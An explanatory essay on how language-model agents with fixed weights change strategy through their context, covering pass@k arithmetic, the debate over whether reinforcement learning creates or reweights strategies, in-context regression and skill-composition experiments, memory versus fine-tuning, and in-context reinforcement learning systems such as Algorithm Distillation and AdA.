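# How a trained model with fixed weights produces new strategies from its interaction history

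## How a model with fixed weights can change what it does

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine those probabilities. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. An agent is a language model connected to something it can act on, such as a code interpreter, a website or a game. Surrounding software carries out the model's outputs as actions and returns the results to it as text. An agent often acts differently on its tenth attempt at a task than on its first because its input has changed, even though its weights have not.

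### The loop

The weights fix a *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each next action for any input. It is usually written π_θ(a | h), where θ is the weights, a is an action and h is the *context*, everything the model receives before it acts. The context includes the task, its instructions and the *interaction history*, which records earlier actions, observations, rewards and messages. An agent with a *blank history* gets only the task, with no record of earlier attempts or sessions.

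One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The model computes π_θ(a | h_t) from the current context h_t, and the software samples an action a_t, which means that it draws one at random according to those probabilities.
2. The environment returns an observation o_t, for instance an error message or a score.
3. The software appends both to the context, so that h_(t+1) = (h_t, a_t, o_t), and the loop starts again.

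An action is usually a long string of tokens, and the same thing happens inside it on a smaller scale, since each token depends on all the tokens before it.

Nothing in the loop changes the model's weights, θ. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model in use as a fixed map from context to next-token probabilities. Temperature (a setting that controls how random the sampling is), tree search and document retrieval change how the software samples from the map or what goes into it, but the map itself stays the same after the agent receives a response. The model's output can still change when its context does, just as a person's tax changes with their income under a fixed tax table.

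Someone who records only the task and the action will still see the behavior change. On the first attempt, the action comes from π_θ(a | task). After two failures, it comes from π_θ(a | task, first failure, second failure). Both are entries in the same table. People sometimes say that the agent has "updated its policy", but this confuses the entry now in use with the whole table.

An agent with fixed weights may still be learning. *A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Moeini, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews agents whose results on an unfamiliar task improve as their context fills with their own attempts and rewards, while the weights θ stay constant. A common hypothesis is that the network carries out some learning procedure on this record in a single pass from input to output. Amayuelas and colleagues, who are otherwise sceptical, leave open whether such computation could amount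 to improving a model of the environment.

The change is often in the model's strategy, meaning a way of acting over several steps in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones. For example, a model follows a strategy when it reads each error message and writes the next command to fit it, but not when it runs a fixed list of ten commands. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, from first action to last.

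### What "absent from training" can mean

People who report a new strategy usually claim that it was absent from training, and they can mean quite different things by this.

In the simplest sense, a strategy is new if the training data contained no instance of it. This is nearly impossible to check for a model trained on a large share of the public internet, because the same strategy can appear in so many wordings and settings. Researchers get around this problem by building small artificial settings. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a network from scratch on data they generated from a known grammar, so they could list exactly which moves the data contained.

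A weaker claim is that the strategy did not appear when a tester ran the model k times from a blank history. This can be measured, but the result depends on k and on the settings. The token limit alone can change it. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) selected problems on which a further-trained model beat its starting model when both had about 4,000 tokens per answer. The starting model scored 0.44 on these problems but 0.80 with 64,000 tokens, so much of its apparent lack of ability was due to the token limit.

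The strongest claim, that the strategy had zero probability, is almost never true. The last operation in a language model is a softmax, which turns a raw score x_i for each token into the probability e^(x_i) / Σ_j e^(x_j). If the scores are finite, every token has a probability above zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that the same is then true of every finite text that the generation rules permit. The exceptions come from the surrounding software, which may forbid certain tokens or keep only the most likely ones before each draw. For example, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, sampled only from the top tokens that together held 95% of the probability. A token outside that set could not be drawn in that context, though it might be inside the set in another.

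Having positive probability is a very weak condition. Yue and colleagues note that if the number of samples, k, is astronomically large, even drawing tokens uniformly from the vocabulary would produce a correct solution. If only behaviour that previously had zero probability counted as new, nothing a language model does would be new. Wu and colleagues therefore treat a problem as accessible only if the probability of solving it exceeds some threshold. When people call a model's behaviour "new", they nearly always mean that it has become likely.

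### How far a history can move the odds

The usual measure of "likely" is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Hence

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Since p is unknown, Yue and colleagues draw n ≥ k samples, count the c correct ones and compute 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k). Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k items out of n, and the fraction is the chance that k samples picked from the n are all incorrect.

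Suppose a strategy has five steps, and a model starting from a blank history gets each step right with probability 0.1, given that the earlier steps went right. The whole strategy then succeeds with probability 0.1^5, or once in 100,000 tries on average. If the history contains useful information, such as a record of why earlier attempts failed, and this raises the probability for each step to 0.6, the strategy succeeds with probability 0.6^5 = 0.07776, or in about 7.8% of tries. Making each step six times as likely therefore makes the whole strategy 7,776 times as likely to succeed.

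| Probability of each step | One attempt | 16 attempts | 1,024 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (blank history) | 0.001% | 0.016% | 1.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 3.8% | 92% |
| 0.6 (useful history) | 7.8% | 73% | over 99.9% |

A tester who ran the agent 1,024 times from a blank history would have a 99% chance of seeing no success, and might well report that the model cannot carry out the strategy, even though it could already take every step. With the useful history, sixteen attempts would more likely than not include a success.

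A run of failures only loosely limits p. If n attempts all fail, any p up to about 3/n is compatible with that result at the usual 95% level, because (1 − 3/n)^n is roughly 0.05. For 1,024 failures the limit is about 0.3%, nearly three hundred times the blank-history figure in the example.

The formula also assumes independent attempts, but when an agent rereads its own record, each attempt depends on the earlier ones and the chance of success changes. The probability of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p_1)(1 − p_2)…(1 − p_k), where p_i is the chance of success on attempt i after all the earlier ones have failed. The right baseline for such an agent is pass@k with each attempt starting from a blank history. If ten attempts with the record do no better than ten without it, the record has not helped, even if the tenth attempt looks very different from the first.

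### Selection and composition

The arithmetic does not show how the history raised those probabilities. In *selection*, the context makes the model use a behaviour it learned in training. In *composition*, the context leads the model to combine known pieces into a sequence that did not appear in training.

Selection has a standard mathematical description, which goes back to Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They considered models trained on documents that each follow one hidden "concept". To predict such a document well, a model has to infer which concept is at work, and when it later receives a prompt with several examples it infers the concept that the examples share. *A Survey to Recent Progress Towards Understanding In-Context Learning* (2024) writes this as an integral over concepts. For an agent with a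 list of behaviours z, the integral becomes a sum:

p(a | h) = Σ_z p(a | h, z) p(z | h).

The first factor is the probability of action a under behaviour z, and the second is the weight of z given the history. Suppose that careful work has a weight of 1% when the history is blank, and that each new entry is five times as probable under careful work as under the alternatives. After three entries, the odds of careful work rise from 1:99 to 125:99, or a probability of about 56%. Careful work has gone from rare to usual through a change only in the weights on the z's. Moeini and colleagues report a similar hypothesis about early in-context agents, in which the network identifies which training task the present one resembles and acts as if it were doing that task.

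The formula can distinguish selection from composition only if someone has fixed the list of behaviours beforehand. If z ranges over every possible sequence of actions, the formula fits any behaviour, and all composition counts as selection by definition. Fixing the list is difficult because different procedures can produce the same answer. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (2026) uses a benchmark built around this difficulty. Each problem has several valid procedures that lead to the same final answer and differ only in the working, and reference labels identify each procedure.

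A test of composition has to show that the model has each skill, then test it on combinations excluded from training. *OMEGA* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, trains models on two skills separately and excludes every training example that needs both. The models often scored above 69% on the separate skills but failed in almost all cases on problems that required both. A model may solve longer problems simply by repeating a familiar step more often, so holding out longer problems is not enough. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) make this criticism of earlier work in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They use Countdown, a task in which the solver combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target number. They represent each solution as a tree and test the models on tree shapes that were not in training. The models generalized to unseen shapes but remained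 fragile on trees that lean heavily to the right.

Testers have many combinations of skills to hold out, because the number of composite tasks grows exponentially with the number of steps (*Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, 2025). Twenty skills in chains of five already give 3.2 million. If the context is the supposed cause of a new strategy, the tester also has to keep the combination out of the history. An agent that carries out a plan someone pasted into its context has followed instructions, which is a much smaller finding than producing a new strategy.

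### The dispute over reinforcement learning

A dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which does change the weights, shows how hard it is to establish that a strategy is new. In this method, a model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes the kinds of solution that passed more probable. Researchers disagree on whether this creates new strategies or changes how often the model uses strategies that the starting model (the "base model") already had.

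Yue and colleagues argued that training reweights solutions the base model can already produce. The trained models solved more problems than their base models when allowed one attempt per problem (k = 1), but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts, k, grew. In one training run on competition mathematics, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On the thirty problems of a 2024 contest, a trained model with 7 billion weights solved 19, all of them among the 23 that its base model solved. A check of the solutions to only two problems found that the base model would readily have produced the trained model's solutions.

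Later measurements on released models mostly agree. Wu and colleagues gave models between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per problem in their main comparisons. One heavily trained model solved 48 problems that its base model never solved, but failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. Yang compared twenty trained models with the models they were trained from and found 144 physics problems that only the trained model solved in eight attempts. When Yang resampled or read the solutions, 3.5% of these gains were confirmed.

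*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) offers a theory of the pattern in which a policy is a set of weights w over strategies. Strategy j solves problem x with probability q_xj, so the chance of solving x is Σ_j w_j q_xj. Training multiplies each w_j by an exponential in that strategy's average success and rescales the total to one, so one strategy can gain weight only if others lose it. If every strategy is the only route to some problems, any rise in pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some problem. The proof helps show what is lost when training selects among strategies, but it assumes a fixed list of strategies, so it cannot show that training never adds new ones.

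Abdulsalam and colleagues looked for this in a network trained on single moves in a grammar of twenty symbols. Each move expanded a symbol into a string or contracted the string back into the symbol. The later task was to contract a long string to one symbol within 256 tokens, and in the harder groups of problems the ordinary sequence of moves was too long to fit. On the two hardest groups, of sixteen problems each, the base model solved nothing in 1,024 attempts per problem. After reinforcement learning, the model solved such problems within 16 attempts by using valid shortcuts that the original data had never shown as single moves. For instance, if "ae" contracts to "c" and "bc" contracts to "a", the trained model would contract "bae" straight to "a".

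This is good evidence of composition, since the contents of the data are known and a program checked every move. It does not show that the base model gave the shortcuts zero probability, since 1,024 failures on a problem are consistent with a success rate of 0.3%. According to the paper, the base model supplied the ingredients and training built the procedures. The ingredients mattered a good deal, since a control model that had seen about as many contractions, but fewer in unbroken chains, hardly developed shortcuts. In a second experiment, on logic circuits, the pretrained model Qwen3-4B learned shortcuts and applied one that training had never required in 7 of 9 cases, but it applied a differently built shortcut in 0 of 11.

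In other controlled work, by contrast, no new method appeared. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught a small model to solve disguised arithmetic problems forwards, backwards or by a random choice of the two. Reinforcement learning took the model with both methods from about 80% on short problems to at least 95% on longer ones, mainly by choosing the method that suited each problem. Models with one method levelled off at about 60% (forwards) and 50% (backwards). The forward-only model never learned to work backwards, although doing so would have helped it considerably. The model with both methods had little to gain from a third, since the two together already earned nearly all the reward.

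Part of the disagreement is over words. Yue and colleagues count a line of reasoning as already present if the base model can produce it in a realistic number of samples, while Abdulsalam and colleagues ask whether the complete procedure was already available to use. The rest of the disagreement looks empirical. Most of the measured gains in released models come from reweighting, but composition does occur where the reward requires it and the base model has practice chaining the pieces. For a commercial model with unpublished training data, it is usually possible to show only that training or context made a strategy likely.

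### When the context is gone

A change in the weights and a change in the context can produce identical behaviour until the agent starts again with an empty history. An agent changed by reinforcement learning still shows the new behaviour then, while one changed only through its context returns to π_θ(a | task), which in the five-step example means one success in 100,000. The second agent can also lose the new behaviour mid-session, because a context has a maximum length and the software has to drop or condense old entries when it fills up.

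The usual way to restore the behaviour in later sessions is *memory*, which is text stored outside the model and put back into its context. Memory works only to the extent that the stored text changes the model's probabilities as the full record did. A summary that omits why the third attempt failed may leave the probability of the decisive step at 0.1. Amayuelas and colleagues similarly require that what a "curious" agent gained from interaction still shape its actions after the observations have left the context, and storage alone does not meet that requirement. Test-time training changes the weights while the model works on the task, so the effect no longer depends on the text. A change made through memory still does, so deleting the file removes it, and copying the file to a second agent with the same weights can pass on a strategy that the second agent never had to work out.

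## Solving new tasks and combining known skills from examples in the prompt

Researchers can most easily study whether a network with fixed weights can go beyond its training by using problems so simple that they can list everything the training contained. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only on linear regression. They chose how many different regression tasks the training data contained, then tested the networks on tasks outside that set.

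### Regression with a known list of training tasks

A task here is a vector w of eight slopes, one for each number in the input x. Each example pairs an x with a target y, which equals w·x plus random noise of variance 0.25. The network receives up to 16 examples from a single task and predicts each target from its input and the pairs before it. Only those earlier pairs contain information about which w applies.

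Raventós and colleagues drew M vectors from a standard normal distribution before training. Every training sequence used one of these vectors with new inputs and noise. The main network had 8 layers and trained on 128 million sequences (500,000 steps of 256). They then tested it on new vectors from the same distribution without changing its weights.

The best possible predictor for this problem has an exact formula, which depends on what one assumes about w. Suppose first that w must be one of the M training vectors. The best estimate is then the average of those vectors, each weighted by its posterior probability, meaning its probability in light of the examples so far:

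ŵ = Σ_i p_i w_i, with p_i proportional to exp(−Σ_j (y_j − w_i·x_j)² / 2σ²).

Here σ² is the noise variance and j runs over the examples. A vector whose predictions are far from the targets gets a weight near zero. This is the same mixture formula as for selection, with the training tasks as the list of behaviours, except that here the researchers know the list.

Now suppose that w could be any vector from the normal distribution. The best estimate is then ridge regression:

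ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)^(−1) Xᵀy,

where the rows of X are the inputs, y holds the targets and I is the identity matrix. The training vectors appear nowhere in this formula. The term σ²I pulls the estimate towards zero while examples are few.

The difference is easier to see with one slope instead of eight. Suppose each training task had a slope of either 1 or 3, the true slope is 2.6, every example sits at x = 1, and the targets average 2.6. Let the noise variance and the prior variance (the spread of slopes that ridge assumes) both be 1. Each example then multiplies the odds of slope 3 over slope 1 by about 3.3 on average, so after ten examples the odds are roughly 163,000 to 1. Ridge estimates the slope by dividing the sum of the targets by one more than the number of examples.

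| Examples | Weighted average of slopes 1 and 3 | Ridge regression |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.54 | 1.30 |
| 5 | 3.00 | 2.17 |
| 10 | 3.00 | 2.36 |
| 100 | 3.00 | 2.57 |

The weighted average is closer at first because, while it is still uncertain between 1 and 3, its average happens to fall near 2.6. With more examples it gets worse, settling on 3, the nearest slope on its list, and it stays there however much data is added. Ridge is closer from the sixth example on and keeps approaching 2.6.

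If the true slope had been 3, the weighted average would have been almost exactly right after five examples, while ridge would still have given 2.73 after ten. Training scores the network only on the training tasks, where the weighted average has the lowest possible error. A network that minimised its training error perfectly would therefore compute the weighted average and fail on new slopes.

### The task-diversity threshold

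When the number of training tasks, M, was at most about 64, the network's error on those tasks closely tracked that of the weighted average, and it did much worse than ridge on new tasks. With more training tasks, the network behaved less like the weighted average and more like ridge. It did far better than the weighted average on new tasks, but its error on the training tasks was somewhat higher.

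Raventós and colleagues doubled and quadrupled the number of sequences per task to test whether the network had failed to memorise thousands of vectors only because it had too little training on each task. The extra training pushed the network's predictions further from ridge between 2^10 and 2^14 tasks (16,384), but closer to it from 2^15 tasks (32,768). The researchers call this crossover the task-diversity threshold. A smaller network with 4 layers crossed over between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks, and training it four times as long did not move the threshold.

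The network also outperformed a predictor that replaced each training vector with a cloud of nearby vectors. The researchers built this predictor to test whether the network had memorised the vectors only roughly, since rough copies would also cover the gaps between them. They chose the width of the cloud to give the lowest error on new tasks.

They also tested vectors on the path between two training vectors, where the halfway point is usually far from any training vector. With 32 training tasks, the network matched the weighted average along these paths and did worse than ridge regression in the middle. With 1,024 tasks, it beat the weighted average but not ridge regression, and with 32,768 it did as well as ridge regression even at the halfway point.

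The threshold varies with the training setup, the transformer's size and the number of inputs. Stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, lowered it but also somewhat reduced accuracy. Making the small network deeper or wider raised it, so a network with more capacity needed more training tasks before it stopped relying on its list of those tasks. The threshold was roughly 2^14 tasks with 8 inputs, 2^15 with 16 and 2^16 with 32. This growth is slow compared with the number of vectors needed to cover the space of possible tasks, which rises exponentially with the number of inputs.

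Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, later derived growth of this kind for a simplified transformer. Linear attention keeps the step in which a transformer compares its inputs with one another but drops the normalisation and the fully connected layers, so its error can be calculated. Let d be the number of inputs and k the number of training tasks. Lu and colleagues measure memorisation as the gap between the error on new tasks and the error on training tasks. In a limit where d is very large, prompts are long relative to d and training data is plentiful, the gap is proportional to 1 − k/d while k is below d, and zero once k exceeds d. Roughly speaking, the network has to learn how task vectors spread out in d dimensions, which takes about d of them. The memorising estimator would need a number of tasks exponential in d to close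 the same gap.

The theory accounts for the proportional growth much better than for the actual numbers. The thresholds Raventós and colleagues measured are about 2,000 training tasks per input at all three sizes, not the one that the theory predicts. The two groups also define the transition differently, and some of Lu and colleagues' derivations rest on plausible but unproven steps, which they support with simulations.

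Above the threshold, the network applies one general procedure learned in training, something close to ridge regression, to the new numbers in the prompt. Calling this composition would be a stretch, since every test task was still a linear rule from the distribution that had produced the training vectors. But the network isn't just selecting from the list of training tasks either, because it predicts well for slopes that aren't on the list. Its behaviour would count as selection only if the list also included the general procedure itself.

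Both results concern small models built for the experiment. Raventós and colleagues leave open how the threshold carries over to language, where there is no agreed way to divide a training corpus into tasks or count them. Their practical lesson is that more data without more variety can make learning from the prompt worse.

### Combining two skills that the prompt shows separately

Regression involves one kind of task, but an agent that works out a new strategy usually has to combine two or more skills. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (October 2025) tests this directly on 12 open language models from the Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek families, most with 7 to 70 billion weights.

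The tasks use made-up notation for familiar operations. An asterisk before two words means "replace each word with its opposite", so "* Dry Lie" becomes "Wet Stand". A hash sign after two words means "swap them", so "Sad Less #" becomes "Less Sad". The combined query "* Rich Humble #" should give "Proud Poor". The models can already name opposites, but only the prompt links the asterisk to them. The test suite has nine such pairings, which also use capitalisation, past tenses and small sums.

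Each prompt contained between 2 and 30 examples of each simple task and between 0 and 10 examples of the combined task, in random order. More combined examples raised accuracy on combined queries, but surprisingly, more examples of the simple tasks usually lowered it. For the 13-billion-weight Llama model, going from 2 to 30 examples of each simple task lowered average accuracy by 7.5%.

When the models answered wrongly, they often carried out only one of the two operations. With more examples of opposites in the prompt, their answers to combined queries looked more like plain opposites, without the swap. The models seemed to select the task whose examples resembled the query and apply it alone, instead of combining the two, so each added simple example made the wrong match more likely.

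The models matched examples mostly by their symbols. The number of simple examples had almost no effect when the researchers changed the symbols in the combined examples, but it still mattered when they kept the symbols and changed the words. In the 7-billion-weight Mistral model, attention outputs were about as similar between simple and combined queries as within each group, which suggests that the model didn't process combined queries as a different kind of problem.

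Showing the intermediate result, a format known as chain of thought, helped less than one might hope. The models copied the two-step format but could still apply the wrong operation in a step. For "* Grow Respect #", one model correctly wrote "Shrink Disrespect #" as the first step but then wrote "Respect Grow". The second step should only have swapped the words, but the model also took their opposites again, which undid the first step.

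The researchers then labelled the steps by rewriting every simple example as a combined example with gaps. An example of opposites became "Step1: * Dry Lie, Step2: Wet Stand, Step3: ???". The table below shows the accuracies of some of the models, in per cent, with 30 examples of each simple task and 2 of the combined task. The last row is a plain average over all twelve models.

| Model | Plain examples | Intermediate results shown | Steps labelled |
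|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 32.6 | 42.2 | 47.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.6 | 45.9 | 47.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 80.8 | 77.6 | 87.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.2 | 92.2 | 91.3 |
| DeepSeek-distilled 8B | 58.2 | 60.7 | 75.1 |
| Average of all 12 | 63.6 | 66.7 | 73.4 |

Intermediate results alone lowered accuracy for five of the twelve models. Eleven of the twelve were more accurate with labels than with plain examples. So most of these models had the skills and could use them, but had trouble working out which skill each step required.

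A short theoretical analysis in the same work explains why the alignment helps so much. Suppose a task has T steps and each step is one of H possible functions. If a learner treats the whole task as a single unknown function, it faces H^T candidates, and the number of examples it needs grows with T ln H. If it knows which example belongs to which step, that number grows only with ln H + ln T. For ten steps and a hundred functions, T ln H is about 46 and ln H + ln T is about 7.

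Practicing skills in combination also seems to matter when training updates a model's weights. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) taught models to chain string operations, first by having them imitate worked solutions and then by reinforcement learning. When one operation was left out of the reinforcement stage, practicing that operation alone did not close the gap, but practicing chains that contained it did.

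The language-model numbers support only limited conclusions, for two reasons. First, most of the prompts, including all of those behind the table, contained examples of the same combination as the query. A correct answer to such a prompt shows only that the model can pick up a combination from two demonstrations. The failures are more informative, since the models went wrong even with that help. Second, the results may be out of date. The researchers say they did not test the most powerful models of the time, and the newest Llama model in the set already reached 92% with intermediate results shown. The pattern is solid for mid-sized open models of 2023 to 2025, but it is unclear how much of it remains in the strongest models of 2026.

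### One demonstration at the right length

A more recent experiment changed a single demonstration and kept everything else the same. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 150 million weights from the company Pathway, built to solve small visual puzzles. Each puzzle demonstrates a hidden rule with a few pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to apply the rule to a new grid. The model, which is not a transformer, reads the demonstrations one after another into a recurrent memory, an internal state that changes while the weights stay fixed. It then computes its answer over many internal steps without writing out any reasoning. Pathway keeps the exact design and training recipe private.

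In one family of puzzles, the rule was to sort coloured bars from shortest to tallest. The demonstrations had two to four bars. When allowed two candidate answers, the model was nearly perfect on test grids with up to five bars, but it solved only 29 of 36 grids with six bars, 8 of 24 with seven and 1 of 24 with eight.

Engdahl and colleagues then gave the model byte-identical eight-bar test grids again under two sets of demonstrations. One set went no higher than three or four bars, while the other included a demonstration with eight. Including the eight-bar demonstration raised exact answers from 0 of 24 to 12 of 24 when only the first candidate counted, and to 13 of 24 when either of two candidates counted.

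The sample is only 24 grids, so a score of half is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 69%. The grids probably come from only 12 puzzles, since each puzzle in this family had two test grids. The rise is too large to be luck, but its size is uncertain. It was also only partly repeated in the other family the researchers tested this way, which used nested frames. There, a demonstration at the full depth of five raised the score from 19 to 24 out of 24 when two candidates counted, but just from 15 to 16 when only the first did.

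The rise also isn't a case of composition, because sorting eight bars only repeats the steps of sorting four. In the earlier run, only 3 of the 24 eight-bar answers had the right dimensions, so the long demonstration may have helped partly by showing how big the answer should be. Still, a tester who used only the short demonstrations would have recorded a score of zero.

The same model also had to combine operations. It could move a small pattern to a marked spot, rotate it or reflect it, each in 72 of 72 cases. When the demonstrations combined a move with a rotation, it again solved 72 of 72, but when they combined a move with a reflection, it solved 47. It swapped two colours correctly in 26 of 72 cases when that was the only operation, and in none when the swap was combined with a move. Because the model had hardly learned the swap, the combination alone can't explain the zero. But it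 had been equally reliable at rotation and reflection on their own, so perfect scores on separate skills did not predict the score on a pair. These results come from one unusual puzzle solver, and large language models may not have the same strengths and gaps.

### Does retrieved memory need far more examples than fine-tuning?

An agent that stores its experience as text and looks it up later depends on what it can infer from examples in its context. Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that this puts it at a severe disadvantage to an agent whose weights are changed by further training on the same experience (fine-tuning). They support this with a theorem about combinations.

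The theorem concerns k basic concepts, for instance a hundred drugs, and a rule that gives an outcome for every pair. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 pairs, and the agent has stored the outcomes of n of them. When a query is about a stored pair, the agent looks up the correct answer. For a new pair, the software retrieves some stored examples and the fixed model has to infer the outcome from them. The theorem assumes that the model's accuracy on new pairs never exceeds some ceiling α below 1, however well it reasons over the retrieved examples. Xu and colleagues call this assumption bounded in-context composition.

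The rest is a few lines of algebra. Overall accuracy is at most (n + (N − n)α)/N, because the stored pairs contribute certainty and the others contribute α. If the target accuracy is 1 − δ, then

n ≥ N (1 − δ − α)/(1 − α).

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs, and the agent has to store 3,960 of them to reach a target accuracy of 90% with a ceiling of 50%. With 200 concepts and the same target and ceiling, it has to store 15,920. The number of pairs it has to store grows with the square of the number of concepts. The number of examples fine-tuning needs depends on the rule's complexity and the target accuracy, so it stays the same as concepts are added if the rule stays simple.

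The number of stored pairs needed depends on α. If this ceiling rises from 50% to 80%, the hundred-concept agent needs 2,475 stored pairs. At 90% it needs none, because the model already reaches the target on pairs it has never stored. The theorem then gives no reason to prefer fine-tuning, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge. They present α as something to measure in each domain.

In the regression experiments, the assumption of a low ceiling holds for some networks and not others. A network trained on 64 tasks fits it well, since its predictions for a new slope keep reverting to the slopes it was trained on. A network trained above the diversity threshold infers new slopes from 16 examples about as well as any method could, so it has no ceiling low enough to matter. Whether the assumption holds therefore depends largely on how varied the model's training was in relation to the rule it now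 has to infer. A low ceiling is more likely for a rule unlike anything in training, such as a company's private convention.

The example that Xu and colleagues work out in full shows the weak point. The concepts are whole numbers, and the rule maps a pair (a, b) to the remainder when ab + c is divided by a prime p, where c is an unknown constant. One solved pair is enough to find c. If p = 7 and (3, 4) gives 1, then 12 leaves remainder 5, so c must be 3. A fine-tuned learner already limited to rules of this form therefore needs almost no data. But a fixed model with access to the form of the rule could do the same subtraction in its context and answer every other pair correctly. The example distinguishes the two models only because Xu and colleagues assume that fixed language models are poor at arithmetic with large primes. A model that can run a few lines of code would not have that limit.

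The comparison is also uneven because the theorem makes favorable assumptions about fine-tuning but not about retrieval. It assumes that the true rule lies within the class the learner considers and that training finds a rule that fits, while it assumes that retrieval fails up to a fixed rate. One could just as easily assume that the model reads its context well and that training works badly, and get the opposite result. If the outcomes followed no rule, like a table of random numbers, both the fixed model and the fine-tuned one could only guess on new pairs. Fine-tuning has an advantage only for rules that are simple enough for training to find but too hard for the model to infer from its context.

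Xu and colleagues had to correct their first argument that such a ceiling must exist for structured rules. They had reasoned that a few examples can't identify which rule applies, so predictions must often be wrong. But two rules can differ on very few pairs, and then choosing the wrong one causes almost no errors. The corrected argument requires the candidate rules to disagree on a substantial share of pairs. The correction doesn't affect the theorem, because the theorem takes the ceiling as a premise.

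The measurements that Xu and colleagues cite don't settle whether a model generalises better from what is stored in its weights or from text in its prompt. Mosbach and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on a few examples and putting examples in the prompt generalised about equally well when models and data were matched. Yao and colleagues (2026) found that agents did better when they stored their reflections in weights rather than as text, and that the difference was larger on types of question they had not practised. Xu and colleagues propose a direct test. Agents with the same base model would meet concepts only in isolation over many sessions, then answer questions that combine them. One agent would retrieve past episodes, another would retrieve written summaries of rules, a third would have its weights updated, and a fourth would combine these methods. All four would get the same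 number of examples and the same amount of computing. Xu and colleagues have not run such a comparison on a frontier model.

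## Agents trained to improve over repeated attempts

The prompts in the regression and puzzle experiments included solved examples. An agent facing an unfamiliar task usually has none, so it must act to get information, sometimes by trying things that will probably fail. Researchers have trained networks to do this and to improve from one attempt to the next while their weights stay fixed. Moeini and colleagues trace the idea to 2016, when two groups trained networks with memory to adapt to new tasks through trial and error. Two later systems from DeepMind, Algorithm Distillation and AdA, extended it to a much wider range of tasks, and the current work on language models builds on them.

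### Algorithm Distillation

A network that imitates an expert sees successes without the search that led to them. Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, had a network imitate the whole process of learning instead:

1. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm from scratch on each of many tasks and saved every observation, action and reward, from the first clumsy moves to competent play.
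2. They trained a transformer to predict each recorded action from the record before it.
3. They froze the transformer's weights and gave it a new task with an empty context, which then filled with its own actions and rewards.

Training minimises the loss

L(θ) = −Σ_n Σ_t log P_θ(a_t^(n) | h_(t−1)^(n), o_t^(n)),

where n runs over the tasks, t over the steps, h is the history so far and o is the current observation. Each term is small if the network gave a high probability to the action that the recorded learner took. The loss doesn't reward success at all, and rewards enter only as part of the history. The network improves because the learners it imitates were improving. If the history shows a learner that has just begun to find the goal, the best prediction is a learner that will soon find it more often. Acting on that prediction puts a better attempt into the context, which raises the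 next prediction further.

This works only if the context spans several attempts, which researchers call episodes. A learner's policy changes little within one attempt, so a network that sees only the current attempt can at best copy the learner's present level. It also can't use information from earlier attempts. In the Dark Room environment, for example, the agent starts in the middle of a 9 × 9 grid and has to find an invisible goal square within 20 steps. Searching the other 80 squares takes at least four attempts, and an agent that forgets its earlier attempts can't tell which squares it has ruled out. Laskin and colleagues varied the context length and found that improvement first appeared with a context of about one attempt, but near-optimal learning needed two to four.

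A harder version hides both a key and a door, which makes 81² = 6,561 possible tasks. The network saw fewer than 2,000 of them in training and became nearly optimal on test tasks that were mostly new. A transformer trained the same way, but only on expert play, failed to explore or improve in most environments. When the researchers started both networks with a record of a half-trained agent's play, the one trained on expert play stayed at about that agent's level, while the other kept improving until it was close to optimal.

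The network needed less experience on a new task than the algorithm it had imitated, although that algorithm performed slightly better in the end. Keeping only every tenth attempt from the training records sped the network up, because each recorded attempt was then a bigger improvement on the last. A network that imitates a learner also copies its faults, so Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Filtering Learning Histories Enhances In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, favoured training records with large gains and few setbacks. This improved results on both grid and robot-arm tasks.

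### AdA

DeepMind's AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, learned from its own trial and error instead of from records. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it in XLand 2.0, a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Each task has a layout, objects, a goal and rules for what happens when objects meet. For instance, a yellow sphere and a black cube may turn into a purple cube when they come close. The agent sees the world in first person, and some or all of the rules may be hidden.

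AdA gets several attempts at each task, lasting 10 to 40 seconds each. The agent keeps its memory when the world resets between attempts. This memory is a transformer that can use stored internal states from earlier steps. In the largest version tested, it covered about 4,200 steps, enough for 14 attempts of the maximum length.

On the first attempt at one held-out task, AdA tried out objects, reached a dead end and scored 0. On its second, with 20 seconds of experience, it found a valid solution and scored 13. On its third, it refined that solution and scored 16. Averaged results on a task called *Wrong Pair Disappears* showed the same pattern. With one or two attempts, AdA tried different combinations of objects, and with eight it fetched the right ones more directly.

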